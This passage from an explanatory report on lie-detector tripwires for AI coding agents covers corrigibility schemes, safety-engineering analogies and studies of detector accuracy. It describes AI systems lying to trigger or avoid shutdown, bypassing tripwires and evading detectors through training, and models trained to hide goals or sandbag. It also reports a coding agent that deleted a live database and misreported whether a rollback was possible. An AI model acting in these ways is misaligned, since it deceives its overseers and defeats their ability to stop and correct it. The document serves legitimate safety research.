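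The method can also give a system a reason to cause its own shutdown. Suppose a system receives a reward of 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 on average. But if the system first builds a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, it avoids shutdown only when the coin lands heads. The correction is based on the reward the system expects without a shutdown, which is now 10, so the system receives 10 either way. It acts as if pressing the button after bad luck could prevent the bad luck. Similarly, a coding agent could commit in advance to telling a blatant lie whenever its tests fail, so that the tripwire stops it in exactly those cases.

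Armstrong doubted that humans could sort possible futures in the way the correction requires, and thought it dangerous to leave the task to the system. More generally, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward score can satisfy all of the requirements Soares and colleagues set for a correctable system across a broad class of environments.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) have nevertheless trained a related kind of indifference into small agents, in experiments that Thorstad discusses. They rewarded agents in simple grid worlds both for collecting coins efficiently and for showing no preference between shorter and longer games, and the agents learned to do both almost perfectly. Thorstad objects that these agents also pass up chances to extend the game and collect more coins, and that the resulting loss can grow without limit. An agent of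 this kind could still prefer lying to honesty when both led to sessions of the same length.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) try to give a system a positive reason to leave its off switch alone, rather than make it indifferent to being shut down. In their game, a robot wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

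Suppose a coding agent has a fix ready and believes there is a 60% chance that deploying it is worth 10 to the developer and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Deploying it immediately is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting for the developer to decide is worth 6 on average, because a developer who knows which case applies will allow only the good deployment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot facing a perfectly rational human never loses by waiting, and gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

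Such a system doesn't need a deterrent, because it would lie only if it believed that the lie served the human, and it would treat a shutdown as evidence that it was wrong. But a shutdown is evidence of this only if the decision to shut the system down depends on what is good for the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random shutdown to a lightning strike, from which the robot learns nothing. They also note that it would be irresponsible to give a toddler an off switch for the driverless car taking them to preschool.

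The same condition applies when an automatic tripwire decides instead of the developer. If it stops 80% of bad deployments and 5% of good ones, waiting is worth 4.9 to the agent, still more than the 2 from going ahead. If it stops 30% of both, waiting is worth only 1.4, so the agent would rather bypass the tripwire.

Lie detectors make this condition hard to meet, because a system usually knows whether it is lying. A trip may alert an honest system to a mistake, such as a misread test log. But if the system knows its report is accurate, a false trip gives it no new information, and its wish to help the developer becomes a reason to avoid the tripwire.

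The game has drawn several further objections:

- **The system may be wrong about how to learn what people want.** Soares and colleagues imagine one that the programmers have told to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs scenarios in which errors in the system's model of human values remove its incentive to obey shutdown commands.
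- **The system may not value learning.** Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that even a system that does value it may not be certain to learn people's actual preferences.
- **The system may have other sources of information.** Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it might then disable the switch, learn what it needs, and decide for itself.

The objection most relevant to lying concerns private information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI assistant that has written code to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Legacy code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while modern code is worth −5 on version 1.0 and 5 on version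 2.0.

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the human's best policy is to allow it only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. The assistant and the human want exactly the same thing, yet the assistant does better by sometimes denying the human the chance to stop it.

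A lie depends on a similar gap in knowledge. Garber and colleagues show that the assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything relevant that it knows. In some of their examples, though, closing only part of the gap makes the assistant defer less often.

### Systems that want to be shut down

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. A system that can reach its goal by stopping has little reason to gather resources or fight for survival. To get useful work from it, its developers would make shutdown difficult and offer it in exchange for completed tasks.

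The obstacles can also serve as tripwires for dangerous abilities. Developers worried about hacking could lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a capable hacker could open. A system that learned to hack would then use the skill to switch itself off. Conitzer extends this idea to two nested sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a system can do. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability is enough to escape it and reach a shutdown button, while the outer one is as strong as possible. The system's primary goal is to press the button, and if it can't, its secondary goal is to be helpful. It therefore has a reason to trigger the tripwire, whereas ordinary tripwires are unreliable if a system tries to avoid detection.

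However, a tripwire that responds to lies instead of abilities rewards lying. Suppose a coding agent values shutdown at 10 and the other numbers are as before. An honest report is worth 0, an evasive lie 1.5 and a plain lie 9. The agent does best by telling the most obvious lie it can, even if the lie has no other benefit. A better detector makes lying more attractive, since raising the TPR from 80% to 95% increases the value of a plain lie from 9 to 10.5.

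A system cannot trigger the tripwire on the safe until it has the ability that worries its developers. But it can tell an obvious lie at any time, so a tripwire for lies lets a system that wants to be shut down easily avoid doing any work. To encourage honesty in such a system, the operator would instead have to grant shutdown in return for honest work. A system that lied would then have to keep running, which defeats the purpose of stopping liars before they do harm.

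### Misbehaving in order to be stopped

Soares and colleagues warn that a system that values shutdown highly but can't press the shutdown button itself might deliberately cause harm so that its programmers press it. Lying to get shut down is a mild example of this.

Goldstein and Robinson reply that such failures are safe, because the system ends up switched off and its developers can try again. If a system that should draw cute animals produces disturbing images to get itself shut down, the developers can change its environment so that it gains less by misbehaving than by doing the work. Goldstein and Robinson suggest a slow shutdown, which reduces the system's computing power until it can barely function but doesn't immediately fulfil its goal of being shut down. This could also help with lies, since it would limit the harm from a lying system without immediately rewarding it. They argue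 that the objection is decisive only if critics can show that no suitable environment is possible.

Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using shutdown-seeking systems only during development. Once developers had tested their methods on these systems, they could build others with ordinary goals, which would have no reason to misbehave in order to be stopped. Goldstein and Robinson admit that the systems people used would then lack the built-in tripwire.

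The first reply is convincing for disturbing pictures and for lies that the operator catches before anyone relies on them. It is much weaker if the first act of misbehaviour does serious damage, because switching the system off afterwards doesn't undo the damage.

Conitzer is more cautious about the approach and lists the conditions that would guarantee that developers never create a dangerous system. Every dangerous set of abilities would have to come after a weaker set that was already enough to escape the inner sandbox. Developers would have to test a system at that intermediate stage before building a stronger one, the system would have to press the button immediately, and the developers would then have to stop. Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong". The last is especially doubtful, since developers might strengthen the inner sandbox and carry on, like Bostrom's impatient managers.

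Training also might not produce the intended goal. Goldstein and Robinson note that a system rewarded for pressing a shutdown button might come to value pressing the button for its own sake, and disconnect it to keep pressing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a similar failure, in which a system learns to value the steps towards shutdown and stays on to keep taking them.

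Developers could accidentally create a preference for shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson cite research that links shutdown-seeking to consistently negative rewards. Suppose a coding agent has five parts of a failing job left and expects a reward of -0.3 for each. If triggering the lie detector only ends the session, the agent can avoid a loss of 1.5 by telling an obvious lie.

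## Missed lies, false trips and what should happen after a trip

A tripwire can limit the harm from lies even if it doesn't change what the system writes. In that role it resembles the automatic protection in factories and railways, which closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high or brakes a train that passes a red signal. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic protection in general, and IEC 61511 covers its use in process industries such as oil and chemicals.

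Protective equipment can fail to act in a dangerous situation, which engineers call a failure on demand, or act when there is no danger, which they call a spurious trip. For a lie detector, a failure on demand is a missed lie and a spurious trip is a false trip.

The safety standard IEC 61508 grades protection systems by their probability of failing when they are needed. The weakest of its four grades requires a probability below 0.1 and the strongest below 0.0001 (Lundteigen, 2026, *Safety Instrumented Systems*). A lie detector with a true positive rate of 90% misses one lie in ten, so it falls just short of the weakest grade. Even this comparison is generous, because these limits apply to equipment that has to act no more than once a year, while a detector for a popular coding agent might have to act a thousand times a day. But a missed lie about a login page usually does far less harm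 than a burst tank.

### When stopping does harm

Protective equipment has to put a system into a safe state, which isn't always a standstill. An oil platform shuts down because hazards can escalate quickly, but an aircraft has to keep flying to the nearest suitable airport. Some chemical plants have to run until a reaction is complete. Tripping a nuclear reactor stops the chain reaction, but the fuel keeps producing heat, so the cooling system has to keep running. Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, cites a note in IEC 61508 that some safe states last only as long as something keeps controlling the equipment.

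Equipment is fail-safe if a fault or alarm puts it into a harmless state, usually a stop. For example, a spring can close a shutdown valve when the power fails. Equipment is fail-operational if its essential function continues after a fault. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) reserves that term for full performance and uses "fail-degraded" for reduced performance, such as the limp-home mode that lets a car finish its trip slowly. The paper also warns that an automated car isn't necessarily safe in the condition it reaches after a fault, such as standing at the roadside.

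Halting a coding agent may not be safe, even though a stopped agent can't break anything else. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to bring high-risk systems "to a halt in a safe state", but *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that such rules rarely specify what counts as a safe state.

Suppose the login repair includes a database migration, which changes the structure of the live site's database. The agent plans to add a new password column, copy 50,000 passwords into it in a new format, delete the old column, and then switch the site to code that reads the new column. It writes a short report after each step.

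If the copying stops at 30,000 passwords and the agent claims to have copied them all, a halt leaves the site working and prevents the agent from deleting the 20,000 passwords that exist nowhere else. If the agent makes its false report one step later, after the deletion, a halt leaves the site querying a column that no longer exists, and nobody can log in. A false trip at that point would cause the same outage even if the agent hadn't lied.

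The database cannot easily repair this. In MySQL, a widely used database system, the ROLLBACK command doesn't undo changes to a table's structure, as MySQL's *Statements That Cannot Be Rolled Back* explains. If the server halts during a single structural change, MySQL completes or reverses it, so the agent wouldn't leave a column half deleted, but MySQL doesn't do this for a series of changes. The operator can avoid the problem by having the agent switch the site to the new code before it deletes the old column. The login page then still works if the agent is halted between any two steps.

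### Stopping, undoing, restricting and handing over

A full stop is the simplest response to a trip, but Perez observes that control over AI agents is divided among many parties, so stopping one part of an activity may leave the rest running. For example, if the coding agent has delegated the copying to a second agent, that agent may carry on. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends tracking every process that an agent starts or delegates, and having procedures for safely resuming the work if the interruption proves unwarranted. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none that fully explained when operation may resume.

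A rollback also undoes what the agent has done. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for halting the agent and, when necessary, reversing its effects. *Revisable by Design* (2026) explains that an operator can always cut the agent's own context back to an earlier point but can only partly restore the outside world. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability, and that undoing outside effects such as payments and deletions was rarer still.

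*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classified 536 tools that agents can use by how far someone could undo the results. The researchers judged that 333 had no effect to undo and labelled 115 of the other 203 irreversible. These labels are drafts and may be too optimistic. When one of the two researchers rated 148 tools with help from an AI system, 67 ended up in a less recoverable class and six in a more recoverable one.

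Undoing an agent's work can also destroy other people's. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when a colleague edits a file after the agent does. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's edits every time. A more selective method removed only the agent's change if the colleague had edited a different paragraph, but did nothing if both had changed the same line. In Git, which records versions of code, undoing the latest recorded change removed the colleague's change from the project's history instead of the agent's, although the colleague's file stayed on disk. A rollback is therefore safest immediately after a false report, before anyone has built on the agent's work, which gives an automatic detector an advantage over a review the next day.

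Some systems prepare for a rollback by pairing each action with another that reverses it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes one that logs every tool call and runs the reversing actions after an error. If it finds no reversing action, it treats the tool as having no side effects, which would be a serious mistake if the tool had deleted a column. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier instead treats any call it doesn't recognise as irreversible. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes requiring explicit authorisation for irreversible actions, so the operator would have to approve the deletion first.

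The operator shouldn't rely on the agent to say what can be recovered. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database he was using and told him that a rollback wouldn't work. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin then recovered the data himself, and that he thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known what was possible. According to TechTarget, he had already complained that the agent was lying about a unit test.

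After the incident, Replit began work on a planning-only mode, in which the agent can discuss the code but not change it. An operator could put an agent into a similar mode after a trip. A false trip would then do less harm than if it stopped the agent completely, because the agent could still explain its work and suggest a repair. But if the trip came after the agent had deleted the old column, nobody could log in until someone else made the repair.

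Handing the task to a substitute is the closest equivalent to fail-operational design. Stolte and colleagues describe an electronic steering system with two motors. If one develops a fault, it stops applying force and the other steers. The car can carry on normally only if the remaining motor is strong enough alone. For a coding agent, the substitute could be a person or a more trusted model, perhaps a weaker one like the model to which Anthropic has diverted some sensitive requests. The substitute would have to be capable of finishing the migration and would need a record that the first agent couldn't alter, since that agent's own account set off the tripwire.

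The best response therefore depends on the stage of the work. Stopping the system completely is enough after the failed copy, but after the deletion the operator needs a handover or a backup to restore. Either one has to be arranged before the migration starts.

### Why most trips may be false

Suppose a company's coding agents write a million reports a day, and one in a thousand is a lie. A detector that catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest reports would flag 900 lies and 9,990 honest reports each day. Only about 8% of those 10,890 trips would be correct. Spending ten minutes checking each trip would take about 227 people working eight hours a day.

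In general, if a share b of the reports are lies, the share of trips that are right is

bp / (bp + (1 − b)f)

where p is the TPR and f the FPR, as before. When lies are rare, honest reports are so numerous that f matters much more than p. Catching every lie would raise the share of right trips only from 8% to 9%, whereas reducing the FPR to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

Industrial hardware can do far better. In an example from the trade magazine PTQ (2024), a single protective channel causes about one spurious trip in a hundred years and fails to trip in 1% of emergencies. If there is one emergency a year, about 99% of its trips are responses to real emergencies.

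The share of trips that are correct is also a poor measure of whether the tripwire is making the agents more honest. Suppose the agents tell 90% fewer lies after the company installs it. Each day, the detector now flags 90 of the remaining 100 lies and 9,999 honest reports, for a total of 10,089 trips. Suppose instead that the agents lie as often as before but evade the detector so well that its TPR falls to 10%. It then flags 100 lies and 9,990 honest reports a day, for a total of 10,090 trips. The detector misses 10 lies a day in the first case and 900 in the second, but about 1% of trips are correct in both, so even checking every trip would hardly help the company tell the two cases apart.

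To distinguish the two cases, the company has to check reports that the detector didn't flag. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about nine lies if the agents were evading the detector and probably none if they had become more honest. This works only if the company has some other way to recognise a lie, such as rerunning the tests.

Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* distinguishes two kinds of false alarm. A fire alarm can be set off by reflected sunlight, when there is no flame, or by a welder's flame, which is real but harmless. A lie detector can similarly flag a true report or a false report made in honest error.

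False trips interrupt production, strain equipment and make people lose confidence in the alarm, and restarting a plant can itself be dangerous. IEC 61508 nevertheless classes them as safe failures because they normally leave the equipment in its safe state. That classification doesn't suit a coding agent, which a false trip can halt halfway through a migration. IEC 61511 requires designers to estimate how often false trips will happen and account for them, but doesn't specify how. False trips can also weaken the incentive to be honest and tempt operators to turn the safeguard off.

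### Combining several detectors

The company can reduce false trips by requiring more than one detector to flag a report. Suppose each detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, and their errors are independent.

If either of two detectors can set off the tripwire, a lie escapes only if both miss it, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the combined TPR is 0.99. An honest report passes only if both detectors clear it, which has a probability of 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, so the combined FPR is 0.0199. If both detectors have to flag a report to set off the tripwire, the TPR is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the FPR is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

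With three detectors, the company can require any two to agree. Either all three flag the lie, or exactly two do, which can happen in three ways:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

Using f instead of p gives an FPR of 0.000298. For a million reports a day, the results are:

| Rule | TPR | FPR | Lies missed | False trips | Trips that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 0.90 | 0.01 | 100 | 9,990 | 8% |
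| One of two | 0.99 | 0.0199 | 10 | 19,880 | 5% |
| Two of two | 0.81 | 0.0001 | 190 | 100 | 89% |
| Two of three | 0.972 | 0.0003 | 28 | 298 | 77% |

Tripping when either of two detectors flags a lie catches the most lies but doubles the false trips. Requiring both to flag it almost eliminates false trips but misses nearly twice as many lies as a single detector. Requiring two of three improves on a single detector in both respects. Hardware follows the same pattern. In PTQ's example, moving from one channel to a two-of-three arrangement reduces the probability of failure on demand from 0.01 to 0.0004 and the rate of spurious trips from 0.01 to 0.0003 a year.

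The company can require two detectors to agree without doubling the cost of running them, by using a cheap detector on every report and a more expensive one only on the 10,890 reports that the first one flags.

### Detectors that fail together

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the detectors' errors are independent. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when a single cause makes several devices fail together, such as a technician following the same faulty calibration procedure for every sensor in a plant. Two probes that read the same activations can also fail together, because neither can distinguish a lie from an honest report if both produce the same activations. Detectors can also share errors if their developers trained them on the same mislabelled examples.

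A simple way to model this is to assume that a fixed share of each detector's errors affects all the detectors at once. If that share is 10%, the FPR under the two-of-three rule is roughly

0.1 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.009² ≈ 0.0012

The first term comes from shared errors and the second from two detectors independently misjudging the same report. False trips rise from 298 to about 1,240 a day, and the share of trips that are correct falls from 77% to 44%. Shared errors cause about four fifths of the false trips, and adding more detectors of the same kind wouldn't remove them.

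If the detectors share all their errors, three are no better than one, and only 8% of trips are right. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues more generally that AI safety researchers should often prioritise techniques that fail independently over more reliable ones that fail together. Suppose the company pairs its original detector with a worse but independent one, which catches only 80% of lies and flags 5% of honest reports. If both have to agree, 59% of trips are right, compared with 8% when the original detector is paired with a copy of itself.

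Independent detectors may be hard to find if they are all language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who examined 48 programs that coding agents using 23 models had written to the same specification. The programs shared many failures. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. The programming experiment is a reason not to assume that two models from different companies will make independent mistakes about the same report, although it didn't test lie detectors.

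Lundteigen says redundant devices should ideally use different technologies, so that the same fault is unlikely to affect them all. For the coding agent, this could mean combining an activation probe with a program that compares the report with the log and another that reruns the tests. Even then, Rausand counts a layer of protection as independent only if someone can demonstrate that it cannot share a common-cause failure with the others.

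### Setting the threshold by cost

A tripwire that is right only 8% of the time can still be worthwhile if missed lies are very costly. Let M be the harm that a trip would prevent if the report is a lie, and W the cost of a trip if the report is honest. If the probability of a lie is r, letting the report through costs rM on average and stopping it costs (1 − r)W. Stopping it is therefore cheaper if

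r > W / (W + M)

If a missed lie is 100 times as harmful as a false trip, the tripwire should act whenever the probability of a lie is above about 1%. If the two are equally harmful, it should act only above 50%.

The detector's score is not the probability that a report is a lie. The coding agent's report scored 0.93, but if one report in a thousand is a lie and the detector has the rates used here, a flagged report has on average only an 8% chance of being a lie. To turn a score into a probability, the operator needs to know how common lies are and how much more often lies get that score than honest reports do. If one report in a thousand is a lie and a missed lie is 100 times as bad as a false trip, a score justifies a trip only if it is at least about 10 times as common among lies as among honest reports. If the two errors are equally bad, it has to be at least 999 times as common.

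An operator who knows only the TPR and FPR at a few thresholds can compare one threshold with the next. Suppose a lower threshold raises the TPR from 90% to 95% and the FPR from 1% to 3%. The lower threshold catches 50 more lies a day but causes 19,980 more false trips, so it is worthwhile only if a missed lie does at least about 400 times as much harm as a false trip.

Sometimes it is better to have no tripwire. Suppose a missed lie does 10 units of harm and a false trip does 1. Without a tripwire, the 1,000 daily lies do 10,000 units of harm. With a single detector, the 100 missed lies do 1,000 units and the 9,990 false trips do 9,990, for a total of 10,990. Three independent detectors under the two-of-three rule would reduce the total to 578.

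The harm done by a false trip depends on the response, so the same detector can have several thresholds. In industrial plants, a "high" reading often sounds an alarm and a "high high" reading shuts the process down. If a missed lie does 100 units of harm and an unnecessary review does 1, a review is worthwhile when the probability of a lie is above about 1%. Halting the migration unnecessarily after the agent has deleted the old column might do 50 units of harm, so a halt is worthwhile only above about 33%. Both figures assume that the response would prevent the harm from the lie.

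### Where the comparison with hardware breaks down

Training can make a model's lies depend on how the detector works, whereas a tank's pressure isn't affected by how its gauge works. Perez distinguishes AI agents from escalators, process plants and railways because a sufficiently capable AI system can act strategically to resist being stopped. But even without such a strategy, training can make a detector's measured failure rate wrong.

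Suppose the agents tell 1,000 lies a day. The detector always flags 900 of them and always misses the other 100, which are of a different kind, so its TPR is 90%. The company then trains the agents with a lower reward for flagged reports, and the 900 detectable lies disappear. The detector misses the remaining 100, so its TPR is now zero, although a test on the company's old collection of lies would still give 90%. The training has made the agents much more honest, but the tripwire no longer stops any lies, and every trip is false. If the training had instead replaced the 900 detectable lies with lies of the kind that the detector misses, the tripwire would miss all 1,000.

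Using several detectors doesn't avoid this problem. If the company trains its agents against the two-of-three rule, the lies most likely to survive are those that at least two detectors miss. So even if the detectors' errors were independent when the company measured them, they would largely coincide on the remaining lies.

Hardware failure rates change too, so engineers keep testing protective equipment throughout its life, which can be 15 to 30 years. Rausand distinguishes random failures, caused by ageing or stress, from systematic failures, which have a fixed cause and persist until someone changes the design or procedure. Missed lies are more like systematic failures, since a detector that misses a lie once will usually miss an identical one again. A lie detector is harder to test than a valve because the company needs statements that it already knows to be lies, and those it collects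 may differ from the lies its agents tell after training. It therefore has to collect new lies and remeasure the detector's TPR and FPR each time it retrains the agents.

Under IEC 61508, protection must also be independent enough to keep working when other systems develop faults. An activation probe cannot fully meet this requirement, because its readings come from the model it is supposed to check. Even training unrelated to honesty, such as an update to improve the agent's coding, could change those readings. Rerunning the twelve login tests comes closer to the standard, provided the agent can't alter the tests or the machine that runs them.

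## How accurately current detectors tell lies from honest answers

The detector in the last section's calculations caught 90% of lies and flagged 1% of honest reports. Real detectors have come close to those rates in some tests, but similar methods have done no better than chance in others. The results depend mainly on the kind of lie tested and how sure the researchers could be that it was a lie.

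### How the main detectors work

To build an activation probe, researchers pair each of a set of simple factual statements with an instruction to be honest or to deceive. As the model processes each word, every layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers record the activations at one layer and fit a classifier that scores each word by a weighted sum of them. To check a new answer, they average the scores of its words and flag the answer if the average passes a threshold. They often set this threshold so that the probe flags 1% of answers to ordinary requests.

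A second method asks the model a follow-up question, such as "did you lie in the last message?", and applies a probe to its activations as it answers yes or no. Even if the model denies lying, its activations may differ from those of an honest model giving the same answer. Cooney and colleagues trained their version, Did-You-Lie, on conversations in which a model was honest, lied and then confessed, or lied and then stuck to the lie.

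A third method uses only the probabilities a model assigns to yes and no before it writes an answer. The detector asks 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspect statement and records how far the model leans towards yes on each. A classifier then learns which patterns tend to follow a lie.

A chain-of-thought monitor needs only text. In the version that Cooney and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5 Pro reads another model's reasoning and answer, but not any instructions that might have told that model to lie. It rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counts as a lie. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and answers.

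Researchers usually score lie detectors by balanced accuracy or AUROC. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies that a detector flags and the share of honest statements that it clears, so guessing scores 0.5. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement. It doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging a statement, so a detector with a high AUROC can still flag almost no lies if that threshold is too high.

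### An early result and its correction

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that a simple activation probe caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they could match this only by setting the threshold for flagging an answer as the published code appeared to, from the scores of individual words instead of the average scores of whole answers. When they set it as the paper described, the share of lies caught in a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

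### The AI Security Institute study

The study by Cooney and colleagues, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published in June 2026, is the most careful comparison of the four methods so far. Its first part tested the methods on lies that a prompt had encouraged. The researchers asked each model trivia questions under two prompts, one favouring honesty and the other lying. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to maintain the lie if challenged.

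The test covered 31 open-weight models, whose parameters are publicly available, ranging in size from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The chain-of-thought judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.98 on several of the strongest models, but only 0.52 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models. These four models don't normally write out their reasoning, so the judge's higher accuracy on stronger models was probably partly due to having more text to read.

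The second part tested lies that came from training. The researchers built 13 models with seven kinds of hidden behaviour, including fabricating academic citations when asked about AI safety, deliberately getting maths questions wrong when they are in English, and believing that the user is a woman while denying knowing the user's gender. To make each model, the researchers wrote the behaviour as an instruction, collected a model's answers under that instruction, edited them lightly, and trained the model on the answers without the instruction.

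A model trained in this way might deny its behaviour by reflex, without believing that the denial is false. The researchers therefore kept only answers whose accompanying reasoning showed clear signs of the hidden belief. They also gave some of the models new tasks in which the belief mattered but nobody asked about it. For example, a model that thinks the user is a woman should translate "I went to the bakery" into French using "allée" instead of "allé". Models with a belief about the user's gender acted on it in 60% of these tasks when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming.

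Three of the four detectors did much worse on the trained models than on prompted lies. Their median scores were:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Apollo's probe still scored lies higher than honest answers fairly often, but its threshold for flagging them was far too high for these lies. If it flagged 1% of honest answers here too, its balanced accuracy of 0.52 means it caught about 5% of the lies.

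The chain-of-thought judge still performed well, at 0.82. The researchers acknowledge that this is partly because they kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning, which the judge reads. The score is therefore little evidence of how well the judge detects lies that a model tells without writing down what it believes.

The researchers tested whether training had caused the drop by putting the gender secret back into an instruction and using an untrained model. Apollo's probe and the unrelated questions still performed at chance, so they had never worked on this kind of lie. Did-You-Lie scored 0.85, which suggests that training had weakened the signal it relies on.

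Cooney and colleagues conclude that detectors may be useful as one of several auditing tools, but cannot yet support a claim such as "this model has no hidden goal, with 95% confidence".

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) improved on the earlier probe results with larger probes, which read several layers and many words at once and were trained on about 153,000 labelled conversations. The probes were tested on eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. One probe reached a median AUROC of about 0.91. On the eighth model, which secretly promotes a fictional cloud provider, this probe caught 94% of false denials while flagging 2% of honest ones. It did worst on the maths model, with an AUROC of 0.63, perhaps because that model doesn't believe it has the goal until it sees an example of its own behaviour.

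These tests also included only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged, so they have the same bias as the earlier study. A much simpler measure, how strongly the model leans towards admitting the lie, did equally well. The progress may therefore come partly from the models' awareness of their own lies as well as from better probes.

### Unfamiliar kinds of lie

Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open-weight models, shows how poorly detectors carry over from one kind of lie to another. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on instructed lies were near chance on most of the benchmark's seven datasets. A judge that read the transcripts was the strongest detector overall, but it failed on the hardest dataset, in which a model falsely denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, because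 "I do not know" looks the same whether or not it is true.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested six kinds of probe, trained on other data, on four of the datasets. The probes' average AUROCs were between 0.41 and 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. A probe trained on half of each dataset and tested on the other half averaged 0.93. The activations in each dataset therefore do differ between lies and honest answers, but probes trained on other data don't detect the difference, and in any one dataset it may have nothing to do with lying.

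Al Zami and colleagues looked for signals that would carry over better, using two directions in a model's activations that can be found without examples of real lies. The persona direction is the difference between the model's average activations when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. They derived the knowledge direction by comparing questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer, such as those about private details that no one recorded. The same scripted denial follows each question.

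On Llama 3.3 70B, the best persona direction had an average AUROC of 0.92 across datasets, compared with 0.73 for ordinary probes trained on a single dataset. But it mostly responded to wording. On 78 lies and 112 honest answers that all read "I do not know the answer", the persona direction scored 0.72, within the range of scores for randomly chosen directions. The knowledge direction scored 0.79, just above that range. It also worked on Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma. The lies and honest answers were responses to different questions, so the knowledge direction's result doesn't prove that it measures what the model knows.

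Training a language model to classify lies has a similar weakness. In experiments by Hopkins and colleagues, fine-tuning raised a detector's AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in its training data, but the detector reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds.

Judges that read only text can do well on unfamiliar lies by answering the question themselves, but they won't always be able to do this. In July 2026, 19 teams competed to build the best lie detector. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* describes an entry in which a small judge model first answered the question itself and then assessed the suspect's reply. This entry reached an average AUROC of 0.93 on the validation data, where the organisers' own judge scored 0.76.

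The EleutherAI team then tested how such judges detect lies. They took 120 trivia questions, half of which Gemma, the model being judged, reliably answered correctly and half of which it reliably got wrong, and paired each with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." Three judges still separated false denials from true ones, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. One small judge's ability to answer the question itself predicted which denials were false even better, with an AUROC of 0.82. The judges apparently used their own knowledge to guess which questions Gemma could answer. That works for trivia, but it wouldn't help with information only the suspect model has, such as its own goals.

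### Falsehood, belief and intention

A detector that scores well on a set of lies could be responding to the statements being false, the model not believing them, an intention to mislead, or something else that happens to accompany the lies. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, describes a text-based detector that had learned to recognise which model was writing. It caught 89% of cases of deliberate underperformance when the honest and deceptive answers came from different models, but only 2% when they came from the same model.

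A tripwire triggered by any false statement would punish honest mistakes, while one triggered whenever a model says something it believes is false would catch every lie but also some harmless statements. EleutherAI cites a model that said Ankara was in Turkey, announced that it would give a deceptive answer for the exercise, and then said Ankara was in Luxembourg. Liars' Bench counts this as a lie, even though the model had already told the reader the truth.

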